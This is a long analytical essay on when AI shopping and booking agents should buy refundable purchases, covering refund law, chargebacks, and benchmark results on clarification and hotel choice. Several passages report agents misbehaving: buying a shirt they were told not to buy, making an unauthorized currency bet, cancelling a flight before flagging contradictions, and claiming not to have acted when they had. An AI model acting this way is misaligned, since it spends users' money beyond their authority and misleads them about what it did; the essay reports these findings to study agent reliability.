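A subscription that an agent starts may keep running because the user forgets to cancel it. This could happen if a user asks for "something to watch the football on" and the agent chooses a monthly plan as a sensible small order. For the service with the largest effect, Einav and colleagues estimated that customers stayed for 14.2 months on average, compared with 3.9 if they had paid full attention. At $10 a month, the plan would cost $142 instead of $39. The agent can avoid most of this extra cost by scheduling the cancellation on the day it signs up.

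Infrequent reminders would have a limited effect. In the inattention model, making customers choose again every six months removes only 45% of the extra revenue. An agent should therefore send its reminder soon after the purchase, and always before the refund deadline.

Longer deadlines don't necessarily lead to more returns. A 2016 meta-analysis by Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling found that lenient return policies increased purchases more than returns, and that longer return periods reduced returns. Some buyers may put off the return until it is too late, which lowers the undo rate. Others may get used to the item and stop wanting to return it, which lowers the rejection chance instead. An agent that chooses a shop with a 90-day return period over one with 30 days can't assume its user will send back more mistakes.

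Being able to change a choice may also make people less happy with it. In an experiment that Gilbert and Ebert published in 2002, photography students made two prints and chose one to keep. Some could swap it over the following days, and others could not. Those who could swap liked their print less, and people didn't foresee this effect.

A user who hears that the flight to O'Hare is refundable might likewise keep wondering about Midway. But a user who doesn't know it's refundable is unlikely to cancel it. The agent could reduce the problem by asking once, soon after booking, whether the flight is right, and then treating the choice as settled. It isn't clear how far the result applies to a ticket someone else chose. A slight dislike of a flight also matters less than arriving at the wrong airport.

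### Legal rights to cancel

Sometimes the law requires sellers to offer a free hold or refund. Under the US 24-hour rule, set out in *Customer Service Plan* in the eCFR, the government's online code of federal regulations, airlines must either hold a reservation at the quoted fare without payment for at least 24 hours or let the customer cancel without penalty during that time. The rule applies only to reservations made a week or more before departure. The airline decides which of the two to offer, so an agent can't assume it can pay first and cancel later without penalty.

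A user who writes on Monday about a Wednesday flight therefore has no such right. Until July 2026, American Airlines would have refunded the ticket anyway, because its own policy covered flights at least two days away. The airline now requires a full week, according to CBS News' *American Airlines makes its flight refund policy more restrictive*. Afar's *American Airlines Changes Its 24-Hour Refund Rule* reported in August that United, JetBlue and Southwest already had the seven-day condition and that Delta has none, so the choice of airline can determine whether a late booking has a free cancellation period.

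Customers who cancel late may still get airline credit. The travel writer Zach Griff told Afar that American gives credit for most tickets above its basic class. If the user of the Chicago flight would recover half the fare as credit, and the undo rate is 75% for both tickets, the refundable ticket is worth buying only if the chance of rejection is above 38%.

An agent also has to count the hours correctly. American requires at least 168 hours between ticketing and departure and converts all times to Coordinated Universal Time, according to Travel Extra's *American Airlines tightens 24-hour refund policy to federal minimum*. For a flight leaving at 6 p.m. on a Wednesday, a ticket issued at 7 p.m. the Wednesday before is an hour too late, even though the dates are a week apart.

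Whether a ticket can be refunded may also depend on where the agent books it. American Airlines' *Customer service plan* (2025), which predates the change, offered the 24-hour refund on tickets bought from the airline itself and referred travel agency customers back to the agency. An agent that books through a travel website to save $5 could lose the option of a free refund, which is worth more than $5.

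The European Union gives online shoppers a broader right, but it mostly excludes travel. Under the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, a buyer can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, and for goods the period starts on delivery. The buyer usually pays the return postage. The right doesn't cover hotel rooms, car rentals and leisure services booked for particular dates, or any passenger transport. It also excludes goods made to order and goods that spoil quickly.

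An agent shopping for a European user therefore has little reason to pay extra for returnable shoes, as long as the user can decide within two weeks whether to keep them. The legal right to return a purchase doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms, where a wrong date can waste the whole price.

Since June 19, 2026, a further directive, adopted in 2023, has required sellers that make contracts online to offer an online withdrawal function wherever the 14-day right applies. The function must remain available throughout the withdrawal period, and the seller must acknowledge the withdrawal with its date and time. This should make cancelling easier for agents as well as people, since an agent no longer has to find an email address and send a message without knowing whether the seller received it.

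### When the agent had permission but bought the wrong thing

If the refund deadline has passed, the user may ask the bank for a *chargeback*, the reversal of a card payment after the customer disputes it. Chargebacks typically apply when a thief used the card, the goods never arrived or the seller sent something different from what it advertised.

A misread request doesn't fit any of these cases, because the user gave the agent permission to pay and the airline supplied the ticket the agent ordered. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* explained in November 2026 that the bank treats the agent like someone the customer lent the card to. It named American Express as the only card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI.

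Banks have begun to state in writing that customers are responsible for what their AI agents do with their money, as PYMNTS reported in *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). Researchers cited in Lichtenberg's *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (2026) say nobody is currently obliged to repay a loss caused by an agent's error. In his example, a user asks an agent to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars, and the agent loses the money on an unauthorized bet.

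British users may have a better claim against the company that provides the agent. The law firm CMS argues in *AI shopping agents* that a provider could break consumer law if its agent gets the instructions wrong and so leads the user to buy something they wouldn't otherwise have bought. The provider also can't exclude all liability in its terms. But CMS describes the law as uncertain and untested, especially for agents that buy without final approval, and expects most users to return the goods when the agent makes a mistake.

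Part of the difficulty is proving that a purchase was unauthorized. A bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), by the researcher Aashis Luitel, gives the example of an agent that is told to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

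Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to make that connection with digital signatures. An Intent Mandate records what the user authorized, and a Cart Mandate records the proposed purchase. The seller must also sign the checkout it offers, and the specification describes how to combine these records in a dispute. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) says such protocols provide strong evidence of the facts in the signed records but don't show that the cart matched the user's request. They also work only with sellers that have adopted them.

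Even perfect records may not help a user whose request was underspecified. Suppose the user authorizes "a flight to Chicago before Thursday's conference, up to $400", and the agent buys the $300 ticket to O'Hare. The signed records would show that the purchase met every stated condition, so they would probably support the airline and the bank. In the shirt dispute, the records could settle the matter in the user's favour because the user had forbidden the purchase.

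Luitel's proposed remedy could help more before the purchase than after it. The provider would turn the request into precise limits, which the user would see and approve before the agent started. If the limits included the line "Airport: any", the user might notice the gap and correct it. The approval step would then work as a clarifying question, provided the user reads the limits.

A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct a federal standards agency to identify or develop ways of verifying what a user delegated. Luitel points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence from the request to the final outcome. Even with such a chain, someone would have to decide who pays when the agent interpreted the request reasonably but wrongly.

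For now, a user who wants money back after an agent misreads a request should rely mainly on the seller's refund terms. Kiplinger recommends giving the agent a separate account with a limited balance and turning on instant payment alerts. The alerts may lead users to undo more mistaken purchases, but an alert for "$300, airline" wouldn't show that the agent had chosen the wrong airport.

### Whether agents can read and prove the refund terms

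A refundable price is useful only if the agent can tell what the seller will refund. De Valois-Franklin and his colleagues tested this in September and October 2026 by keeping the shopping task fixed and varying the seller. They fully assessed four large companies, using a specific product or booking, a budget and a refund condition for each. For every condition, they rated whether the company's own website answered the question.

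None of the four offers could be confirmed to meet all the conditions. An airline promised on one page that customers could cancel within 24 hours without penalty, but on another it excluded part of the fare from refunds. A hotel gave its cancellation terms only in the reservation confirmation, which arrives after booking. A subscription company's refund statement covered only the hardware. A resort stated its cancellation rule exactly, but the rule was too strict for the buyer, so an agent could reject the offer with confidence.

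Return terms can be in a format that software can read and still be unclear. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues give the example of "Returns within 30 days, exceptions apply". An agent can easily extract that sentence but can't determine from it whether it may return a pair of shoes.

Unclear refund terms lower the undo rate. If someone would cancel 90% of unwanted bookings in time, but the hotel has a one-in-four chance of refusing the refund, the undo rate falls to about 68%. A room that breaks even at 12% when refunds are guaranteed then breaks even at 18%. An agent can avoid some of this uncertainty by choosing a slightly more expensive room whose terms it can read in full.

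Some sites don't let agents see the terms. The researchers visited the home pages of 555 companies with two programs that identified themselves as automated. At 105 of the sites (19%), neither program could read the page. The share was 43% among the 35 travel sites, but that figure is imprecise because the sample is small. Three of the four companies in the full assessment also blocked these programs from their offer pages, but all three pages opened in an ordinary browser that an AI assistant operated with a person present. An agent that works alone may therefore have less information about refunds than one that works alongside its user.

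The census doesn't show that the sites refused shopping agents in particular. The programs were unknown to the sites, and the researchers didn't send undeclared visitors for comparison. A site that refuses an unknown program may admit one that proves its identity.

If a seller later disputes the terms, the agent also needs evidence of what it saw. In the four assessments, the only evidence available before payment was the agent's own record. The table lists stronger kinds of evidence and what each could establish, following the benchmark's classification.

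| Evidence | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| The agent's own record | The agent reports having seen these terms |
| An offer or confirmation signed by the seller | The seller committed itself to these terms |
| A copy captured by an independent witness | The seller displayed these terms at that time |
| The payment company's record | The amount, seller, time and payment status |

A bank's payment record doesn't include the refund terms, so it can't settle a disagreement about them. An agent that can get a signed offer before paying should keep it. Otherwise, it can save the policy page and the seller's confirmation and, if the two differ, tell the user while there is still time to cancel.

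The full assessments are a small trial, with one visit to each company and one AI assistant rating the results. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues don't claim that unclear terms cause disputes or losses. They also checked 330 online shops by fixed rules. Under one of their two programs, they could work out the full price, including tax and delivery, at only 18 shops. But an AI model that audited a sample of the verdicts on prices, delivery and returns agreed with 62% of them, and most of the errors made the shops look worse than they were. The examples of contradictory refund terms are therefore more informative than the scores.

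### Agents that cancel by themselves

Supporters of refundable purchases can reply that human forgetfulness shouldn't matter, since an agent can record every deadline, such as a subscription's renewal date, and cancel by itself. This is a good answer if forgetting is the only problem, because an agent won't lose interest three months into a subscription.

To undo a refundable purchase, the agent still has to find out that it is unwanted, which often means getting an answer from the user. It then has to get the cancellation accepted and make sure the money arrives. If each step independently succeeds 90% of the time, the undo rate is only 73%, which is too low to justify the premium for the refundable Chicago ticket at a 20% chance of rejection. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the undo rate rises to 86%, which is high enough to justify the premium.

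There is clearly demand for help with cancelling. Einav and colleagues mention several companies that find and cancel unwanted subscriptions for customers, including Rocket Money, which advertises with testimonials about hundreds of dollars in forgotten charges. Testimonials don't show how often cancellations fail, and the merchant benchmark doesn't either, because its programs never opened a booking or checkout page. The customer-service agents in τ-bench handle cancellations, but they work for the airline and have access to its booking system, which a traveller's agent lacks.

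A useful test would give agents a mix of wanted and unwanted purchases on real or realistic websites. It would report how many unwanted purchases they cancelled before the deadline, how many refunds arrived, and how many wanted purchases they cancelled by mistake. The last figure is as important as the others because an agent could cancel every unwanted purchase simply by cancelling everything.

Safety rules and contracts can also prevent an agent from undoing a purchase. The approval gate that Kang and colleagues tested often blocked returns and exchanges, and an agent that has to ask before every cancellation may miss the deadline while waiting for an answer. American Airlines' *Conditions of Carriage* (2026) has a defined term, "automated re-shopping", for software that rebooks the same passenger and itinerary to get a lower fare. An agent that plans to book a refundable ticket and later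 switch to a cheaper one should first check whether the contract allows this.

The agent also needs a rule for when the user doesn't reply. Suppose the cancellation deadline has arrived without a reply, the $300 fare is no longer available, and the user won't cancel later. At a 20% rejection chance, keeping the refundable ticket loses $120 on average, mostly because the whole $360 is wasted one time in five. If the agent cancels, a user who wanted the flight has to buy it again at a higher price. Cancelling is cheaper on average only if that price is below $450.

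But silence may mean that the user is content. If silence lowers the chance that the user will reject the purchase to 5%, cancelling is cheaper only if the new price is less than $79 above the original. When the agent hears nothing, it can often cancel a hotel room in a city with plenty of vacancies. It should keep the last flight that arrives before the conference, though.

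## How agents handle unclear requests in tests

An agent can read the refund premium off the seller's website, and a booking service can estimate the undo rate from its records. The rejection chance is harder to estimate, because the agent has to judge how well it has understood the user. In the flight example, this chance is 20%. If it were 5%, the agent should buy the cheaper ticket.

The 2026 tests below show whether agents notice that a request is unclear, whether they ask about it, and how well their stated confidence matches their results. They don't measure the rejection chance directly. The tested models are older than the best ones available in December 2026, so the exact scores are probably out of date.

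### Clear and unclear versions of the same task

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. One task in each pair contained everything the agent needed. The other was the same except for one change, such as a missing detail or a conflicting fact, that made it wrong to go ahead, so the agent had to refuse or ask. A pair counted only if the agent handled both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25% on average.

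Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back, so their main fault was asking too little. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on tasks where it should hold back than on those where it should act.

The table shows the share of pairs that five of the models handled correctly, for three of the eight kinds of problem and overall.

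| Model | Missing detail | Ambiguous instruction | High stakes | All eight kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 33% | 53% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | 50% | 48% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 33% | 43% | 53% |
| GLM-5 | 49% | 53% | 45% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 43% | 7% | 37% |

Each kind of problem had only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model tried each task once, so differences of a few points mean little. But GLM-5's 53% was the best score of all 17 models on ambiguous instructions, which are the closest match to an unclear purchase request.

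The models were also no more careful when a mistake would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that called for an action, such as sending an email, and in 61.8% of the tasks that called only for a report. This is evidence against relying on an agent to be more careful with a non-refundable ticket, though Liu and colleagues didn't compare actions that the user could undo with ones that the user couldn't.

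Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where agents should have held back, they acted and then told the user that they hadn't. In another 17.8%, they stopped without explaining why, which could leave a traveller believing that the ticket was booked.

Newer models aren't reliably better at holding back. Between generations, Claude models improved at this by 13 percentage points and Gemini models by 22, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing clear tasks but worse at holding back. Liu and colleagues conclude that greater skill at tasks won't close the gap by itself.

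### Shopping agents that can ask

Matsnev (2026) tested shopping more directly in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*. Agents in a simulated online shop received up to 100 requests, half of which Matsnev had made unclear by deleting details such as colour and material. The agents could search, click or ask for clarification. An agent that asked about an unclear request received the full version and carried on.

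With ordinary instructions, which told the agent to ask if the goal was ambiguous, the five models asked for clarification on only 6% to 30% of the unclear requests. Matsnev then had the agent score its confidence in its next action at each step, along with how much the request left open, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (critical details missing). If the second score reached 0.5, the agent had to ask.

The table compares the two versions. The shares for clear requests follow from the precision, recall and accuracy that Matsnev reports.

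| Model | Ordinary: asked when unclear | Ordinary: asked when clear | Two scores: asked when unclear | Two scores: asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 9% | 28% | 11% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 10% | 62% | 70% | 58% |
| GLM-4.7 | 30% | 19% | 83% | 39% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 6% | 57% | 51% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% | 79% | 26% | 84% |

With ordinary instructions, four of the five models asked more often about clear requests than about unclear ones. They asked too much about the clear requests and too little about the unclear ones. One possible reason is that a detailed request is harder to match with a product, so the agent asks when its search fails, whereas almost any shirt matches a request for "a shirt".

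The second score helped GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek considerably and GPT-5.1 hardly at all. But it slightly lowered average success across all the tests, including household tasks and other websites, from 28.6% to 27.0%. GPT-5.1's success in the shop with unclear requests fell from 24.5% to 13.6%. Matsnev found that agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete, and little on choosing the action.

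These figures may overstate the agents' carelessness. Many shoppers who don't mention a colour would accept any, so deleting "black" doesn't always make a request unclear. Matsnev recommends that future tests use requests that were already unclear when people wrote them.

### What to ask and what to look up

An agent can also ask the wrong source a sensible question. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 19,022 steps from the τ-bench customer-service tests by where the missing information was. In 89.1% of cases, the agent could find it in places such as the booking system or the airline's rules. In the other 10.9%, only the user could supply it.

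In one example, a traveller wants a later flight. One agent correctly asks what "later" means, but then asks for a ticket number that it could have looked up. Another looks up the booking and the available flights, never asks what "later" means, and books the wrong flight.

Their method has a model guess several times what the user might want, and then estimate what the agent should do next under each guess. It splits the total uncertainty about the next action into two parts:

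total uncertainty = disagreement between guesses + average uncertainty within each guess

If the disagreement is above a threshold, the agent asks the user. If the guesses agree but the right action is still unclear, the agent looks for more facts. Otherwise it acts. Suppose four out of five guesses about the Chicago trip lead to O'Hare and one leads to Midway, each with certainty. The disagreement, calculated with natural logarithms, is 0.50. This is above the threshold of 0.25, so the agent asks. If every guess leaves the agent equally unsure between Wednesday and Thursday because it doesn't know when the conference opens, the disagreement is zero and the agent checks the programme.

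With this method, a small model, Qwen3-8B, completed 28.2% of the tasks, up from 17.4%, and needed fewer steps. A version that could ask the user but not seek more facts this way reached 25.2%, and one that could only seek facts reached 22.9%. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, improved from 37.1% to 48.2%.

The 89% is probably too high for shopping, because a traveller's agent lacks the access to the airline's records that the agents in τ-bench have. The figure also counts steps, but one gap in the user's request may matter more than ten missing facts about flights. The threshold for asking doesn't account for money, and neither does Deng and colleagues' training method.

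### Preferences that emerge during a booking

In the tests so far, the user knows what they want from the start. *ACCORD* (2026) adds wishes that change during the conversation. It covers shopping and travel, with 100 simulated users for each, and has four kinds of preference:

- Some are firm, but the user doesn't mention them until the agent asks.
- Others are flexible, and the user is only partly disappointed if the agent misses them.
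- Some are impossible to satisfy, so the agent has to explain this and find out what the user would accept instead.
- The rest don't exist until the agent mentions something relevant, as when a traveller realises they need a checked bag only after seeing a fare that includes one.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of five models. In the travel test, where each trip had two to four bookings and about 11 preferences, it earned 81% of the available score but satisfied every preference in only 21% of trips. The other four did so in 4% to 13%. Many real users would tolerate a small miss, so the share of Claude's trips they would reject could be below 79%. But a trip with many requirements is much more likely to be rejected than any one of them suggests. If an agent had a 95% chance of getting each of 11 independent requirements right, it would miss at least one 43% of the time.

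The models did well on firm preferences that they only had to ask about, and worse on impossible and newly formed ones. In the travel test, Claude scored 0.88 out of 1 on unmentioned firm preferences, 0.61 on impossible ones and 0.65 on newly formed ones. In the shopping test, it scored only 0.23 on newly formed preferences. A short list might help more with these than a direct question. A refundable purchase could also help if the user sees the relevant feature only in the confirmation.

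The researchers also tried telling the agents to consider their uncertainty before every step. This made the weaker models ask too many questions. Llama-3.1-70B completed 96% of the travel tasks with ordinary instructions but only 23% with the new ones, because it ran out of allowed messages. DeepSeek-V3.2's completion rate fell from 100% to 57%. Claude sent 7.5 messages per trip instead of 4.5, which would be a poor use of the user's time because its score rose only from 0.810 to 0.816.

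### Training agents to ask useful questions

Training seems to work better than instructions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify*, present a method called CIGAsk that rewards a model for choosing well when to ask and for asking something useful. The second reward depends on how much the user's reply helps:

gain = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

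A fixed copy of the model computes both probabilities. The gain is large if the user's reply names the missing year in a question about a company's accounts, and about zero if the reply only repeats the original question.

A separate bonus teaches the model when to ask. If a question is ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 points for asking about it and loses 0.3 for failing to. If the question is clear, the model loses 0.3 points for asking and gets no points for answering directly.

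Li, Wu and Meng tested the method on questions about financial tables, with an AI model playing the user. With ordinary instructions, a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. After training, it asked on 87% and 26%, and its answer score rose from 0.48 to 0.80. When trained without the bonus for when to ask, the model asked on only 17% of the ambiguous questions. When trained without the reward for useful replies, it asked on 76%, but its answers after asking were worse.

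Suppose 16% of shopping requests were unclear, the same share as in this test, and each question the model asked again cost the user $2. For every 100 requests, the trained model would ask 36 questions, 14 of them about unclear requests. Asking would save the user money overall if clearing up an unclear request saved more than about $5. The untrained model would ask 40 questions, only five of them about unclear requests, so clearing one up would have to save more than about $15.

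It is still unknown whether the results carry over to shopping. The method needs training data with each request marked as clear or ambiguous, and it gives the same bonus whatever is at stake. A version for purchases could base the penalty for not asking on how much money the user would lose. Results for another method, SAGE-Agent, also varied between tests. According to Matsnev, training raised a small model's clarification accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2%. But when Li, Zhang and colleagues tried SAGE-Agent in customer service, success rose only from 17.4% to 21.1%.

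### How accurate the rejection chance has to be

None of these results gives the agent a value for p, and asking the agent how sure it is may give one that is too high. In Matsnev's tests, stated confidence was higher than actual success for every method and benchmark. For GPT-5.1, the average gap was between 24 and 66 percentage points.

If a booking agent said it was 95% sure but was right 71% of the time, it would put the chance of rejection at 5% and buy the $300 ticket. The true expected loss would be $87, compared with $43 for the refundable ticket. The gap between confidence and accuracy may be smaller for purchases, because many of the failures in these tests didn't come from misreading the user. For example, the agent may not have found the right product.

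The scores can still be useful for ranking. When Matsnev compared successful shopping runs with failed ones, GPT-5.1's overall confidence score was higher for the successful run 78% to 88% of the time. Replacing the real scores with random numbers still gave 71% to 81%, because failed runs tended to be longer and the overall score fell with length. Much of the score's apparent accuracy in ranking runs therefore came from the number of steps.

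A rough estimate of the rejection chance, p, can be good enough. Suppose p is equally likely to be 5%, 20% or 40%, and the refundable version of the $300 ticket is equally likely to cost $320, $360 or $450. Assume also that the agent can't reach the user before it buys, but someone cancels every unwanted refundable ticket in time. The table shows the average loss if the agent applies the usual break-even rule with different estimates of p.

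| The agent's estimate of p | Average loss |
|---|---|
| The true chance | $34 |
| Half the true chance | $39 |
| 20% every time | $43 |
| 40% every time (always buys the refundable ticket) | $60 |
| 5% every time (never buys the refundable ticket) | $65 |

An agent that halves every chance loses only $5 more than one that knows the true chances, because it still recognises which requests are riskier. An agent that assumes 20% every time gets nearly three-quarters of the possible saving, because it still responds to the price. The agent that is always 95% sure does worst, and the confidence results suggest that an uncorrected model could behave much like it.

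A booking service can correct the agent's estimates with its own records. It can group past purchases by the agent's stated confidence and count how many in each group users rejected. If users rejected 20% of the purchases that the agent was "95% sure" about, the agent should use 20% as the chance of rejection for similar purchases.

For refundable purchases, the service may not need to know p, because the decision depends on p × a, the rejection chance times the undo rate. This is the share of refundable purchases that users cancel, including cancellations due to changed plans. If that share is above 16.7% for similar bookings, the extra $60 is worth paying, assuming that a cancelled non-refundable ticket returns nothing. The agent still needs to estimate p separately to decide whether to ask a question or place a hold.

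The records need to cover a fairly large number of bookings. If the true cancellation rate is 20%, a sample of 100 bookings will usually show a rate between 12% and 28%. Few users make that many similar bookings, so a service would have to combine records from many people. It should also check that the bookings are comparable. If agents bought refundable tickets mainly when they were unsure, the recorded cancellation rate will be higher than the true rate for requests that the agent understands well.

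### Which hotels agents choose

When an agent doesn't ask about gaps in a request, it fills them according to its own tendencies. *PriceBench*, a test of hotel choices, shows how much these tendencies differ. On a typical booking page, five or ten hotels meet all the user's stated conditions, according to the test's project page, *A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents*.

Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, gave 28 models 3,600 choices between two or three hotels, drawn from 179 real hotels in New York. The price, room type, breakfast and free cancellation varied at random each time a hotel appeared. Kireyev could therefore estimate how much each feature influenced a model's choice. For two hotels, A and B, one version of the formula is

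P(chooses A) = σ(c + β × ln(price A/price B) + γ × (free cancellation A − free cancellation B) + other differences)

Here σ converts any number into a probability, and c is the model's tendency to choose whichever hotel comes first. β measures how the model responds to price and is negative if the model tends to choose cheaper rooms. Free cancellation counts as 1 if a hotel offers it and 0 if not, so γ is the weight the model gives it.

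When models were given the same choices between two hotels, the average nightly price of their picks ranged from $247 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to $393 for Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini. That $146 difference is far more than refundability usually costs. At the European premiums reported earlier, it would account for about $30 to $40 of a $250 room price. A user who doesn't state a budget could therefore lose more from the agent's choice of hotel than from its choice of refund terms.

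Models also differed in how much weight they gave free cancellation. Review scores and star ratings generally mattered most for the models most sensitive to price, but Kireyev reports that free cancellation and breakfast could matter about as much for several models with moderate price sensitivity. Two small models that barely responded to price gave near-zero weight to all the quality features.

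A positive weight on free cancellation doesn't by itself show that an agent is cautious enough, because what counts is the weight relative to price. If the same room costs R refundable and N non-refundable, the model is indifferent between them when γ = |β| × ln(R/N). Combining this with the break-even rule gives the rejection chance at which the model's behaviour would be right:

implied p = 1 − e^(−γ/|β|)

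β was −7.02 for GPT-5.4 and −0.76 for Phi-4 Mini. If γ were 0.5 for both, GPT-5.4 would buy refundable rooms as if it expected the user to reject about 7% of them, and Phi-4 Mini as if it expected 48%. The 0.5 is made up, but the calculation shows how the same liking for free cancellation can lead to very different purchases.

The models' preferences also differ from people's. At a price of $250 a night, they would pay between $68 and $1,071 for one extra point of review score on a ten-point scale, with a median of $269. Kireyev's conversions of earlier research put the value for people at no more than about $61. Five small models mostly ignored the features and chose the first hotel listed, or the one listed earlier, in 88% to 100% of cases. In further tests, telling six models to book for a value-conscious client made all of them give more weight to quality relative to price, so even a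 short description of the user can change what an agent buys.

*PriceBench* can't show whether agents use free cancellation as a hedge. The instructions were only to book one night in New York, with no sign that the traveller's plans might change or that the model might have misunderstood. An agent that hedges well should give free cancellation more weight when the request is less clear, but the request stayed the same throughout the test.

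### A test that includes refundable purchases

None of these six studies scores a refundable purchase, a hold or a small order as a third response to an unclear request. In AgentAbstain, an agent that should hold back fails if it carries out the critical action, even if it could reverse that action later. Matsnev's agents either ask or shop, and an ACCORD trip ends once the agent has made its bookings, so there is no chance to cancel. So an agent can get the same score for booking a refundable room and asking the user to check it as for booking a non-refundable room and saying nothing.

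A better test would let the agent choose between all of these responses and measure how much the user loses. The researchers would set the probability of each possible preference and draw the simulated user's preference at random from those probabilities, which would determine the true chance that the user rejects the agent's best guess. They would vary the refund premium separately, and sometimes make the user impossible to reach. The table shows the right purchase, with the expected loss in brackets, when the non-refundable ticket costs $300, the user can't answer and the seller offers no hold.

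| True rejection chance | Refundable ticket costs $320 | Refundable ticket costs $360 | Refundable ticket costs $450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Non-refundable ($15) | Non-refundable ($15) | Non-refundable ($15) |
| 20% | Refundable ($16) | Refundable ($48) | Non-refundable ($60) |
| 40% | Refundable ($12) | Refundable ($36) | Refundable ($90) |

As in AgentAbstain, the tasks should come in pairs that differ in one detail. For example, the refundable fare might be $360 in one task and $450 in the other, with a 20% chance of rejection in both. An agent that always hedges would fail the $450 task, and one that never hedges would fail the $360 task. Other pairs could replace the flight with a $9 cable, which isn't worth asking about, or with office coffee, where the agent could order one bag. In some tasks, the user could answer questions at $2 each and the airline would offer a $15 hold.

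Like the cancellation test proposed in the previous section, this one should run until the refund deadline has passed and check whether refunds arrive. The simulated user would notice only some of the mistakes. The score would be the total loss compared with buying the right item at the lowest price from the start, including premiums, fees, interruptions and unrecovered payments. Before each purchase, the agent would also state how likely it thinks a rejection is. Researchers could then tell whether a bad purchase came from a poor estimate or from ignoring a good one.

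Simulated users answer more reliably than real ones, a weakness that ACCORD acknowledges in its own test. A smaller version with real shoppers could check the results. Each shopper would write a request in their own words and privately record what they would accept before the agent began. Researchers could then count how often shoppers rejected the agent's choices, including when they had thought their request was clear.

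## What hedging costs sellers and other buyers

A test that scores an agent only by its user's losses leaves out the losses of sellers and other buyers. When an agent cancels a refundable room, the hotel has to find another guest, and a traveller it turned away last week may already have paid more elsewhere. One agent's cancellations hardly matter to a hotel, but if most guests used agents that hedged the same way, the hotel would probably change its terms, and the hedge might no longer be worth its price.

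### Cancelled rooms, held seats and returned goods

A late cancellation costs the hotel the refund minus what it can expect to earn by reselling the room:

seller's loss = price − (chance of resale × resale price)

If a guest cancels a $200 room a month ahead, the hotel can usually resell it for about the same price. If the guest cancels the day before, the hotel might have a 60% chance of reselling it at $150, so it loses $110 on average, minus a little saved on cleaning.

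Guests at independent hotels cancelled 21.8% of bookings made through travel websites in 2025 and 10.6% of those made directly with the hotel, according to Cloudbeds' *2026 State of Independent Hotels Report Reveals Tightening Margins, Shifting Traveler Behavior* (2026). The data cover 90 million bookings in 180 countries, the Irish Hotels Federation notes. Profitroom, another hotel software company, found rates of 19.3% and 12.0% in seven markets, according to Hotel Speak's *As 2027 European Trips Go on Sale* (2026). Both companies sell hotels tools for taking direct bookings, so they have a reason to stress the gap. In *Cancel, rebook, save*, Kmiecik and Antonio found an overall cancellation rate of 12.4% in nearly two million Portuguese reservations from 2022 to 2024.

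Many of these cancellations probably do little harm. Cloudbeds reports that guests cancelled an average of 38.7 days ahead in 2025, up from 34.6 in 2023, which gives hotels more time to resell.

A hold has a similar cost. The $15 hold on the Chicago flight takes a seat off sale for three days. If the user lets it lapse, the airline may have missed a $300 sale to another customer. If 20% of holds lapse, the fee covers the airline's expected loss as long as fewer than 25% of lapsed holds lead to a missed sale. But if agents hold five flights for each one they buy, 80% of holds lapse, and the fee covers the loss only if that share is below 6.25%.

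Shops have to ship, inspect and often discount what customers send back. Returns cost retailers up to 40% of a product's price and lead them to raise prices, according to Carter's *Increased gift returns can mean increased retail prices* (2026). The National Retail Federation's *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025), based partly on a survey of 358 people who work in e-commerce for large American merchants, projects returns of 15.8% of 2025 sales, or $849.9 billion, and 19.3% of online sales. If every return cost the full 40%, returns would cost retailers about 6% of all sales revenue. A customer who never returns anything could then be paying about $3 of the price of a $50 pair of shoes for other people's returns.

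Even a sensible hedge can cost the seller more than it saves the buyer. In the office coffee example, with returns at $1 a bag, ordering nine bags instead of six saved the office $3.30 on average but sent 2.1 more bags back to the shop. Suppose each returned bag costs the shop $4 to inspect and restock, and each bag the office keeps earns it $3. The office keeps 0.9 more bags on average, so the shop gains $2.70 from the larger order but spends $8.40 on the extra returns, leaving it $5.70 worse off.

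### A hotel where every guest books two rooms

Imagine a hotel with 50 double rooms and 50 twin rooms, all at $200 and refundable until the day before arrival. A hundred couples want to stay on the same night, and none has told its agent which beds it prefers. So each agent books one room of each kind and cancels one at the last moment.

The first 50 couples book every room, and the other 50 find the hotel full. The day before arrival, 50 rooms become available again. The hotel resells 30 of them at $150, and 20 stay empty.

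| | One room per couple | Two rooms per couple, one cancelled late |
|---|---|---|
| Couples who can book in advance | 100 | 50 |
| Couples who find the hotel full | 0 | 50 |
| Empty rooms on the night | 0 | 20 |
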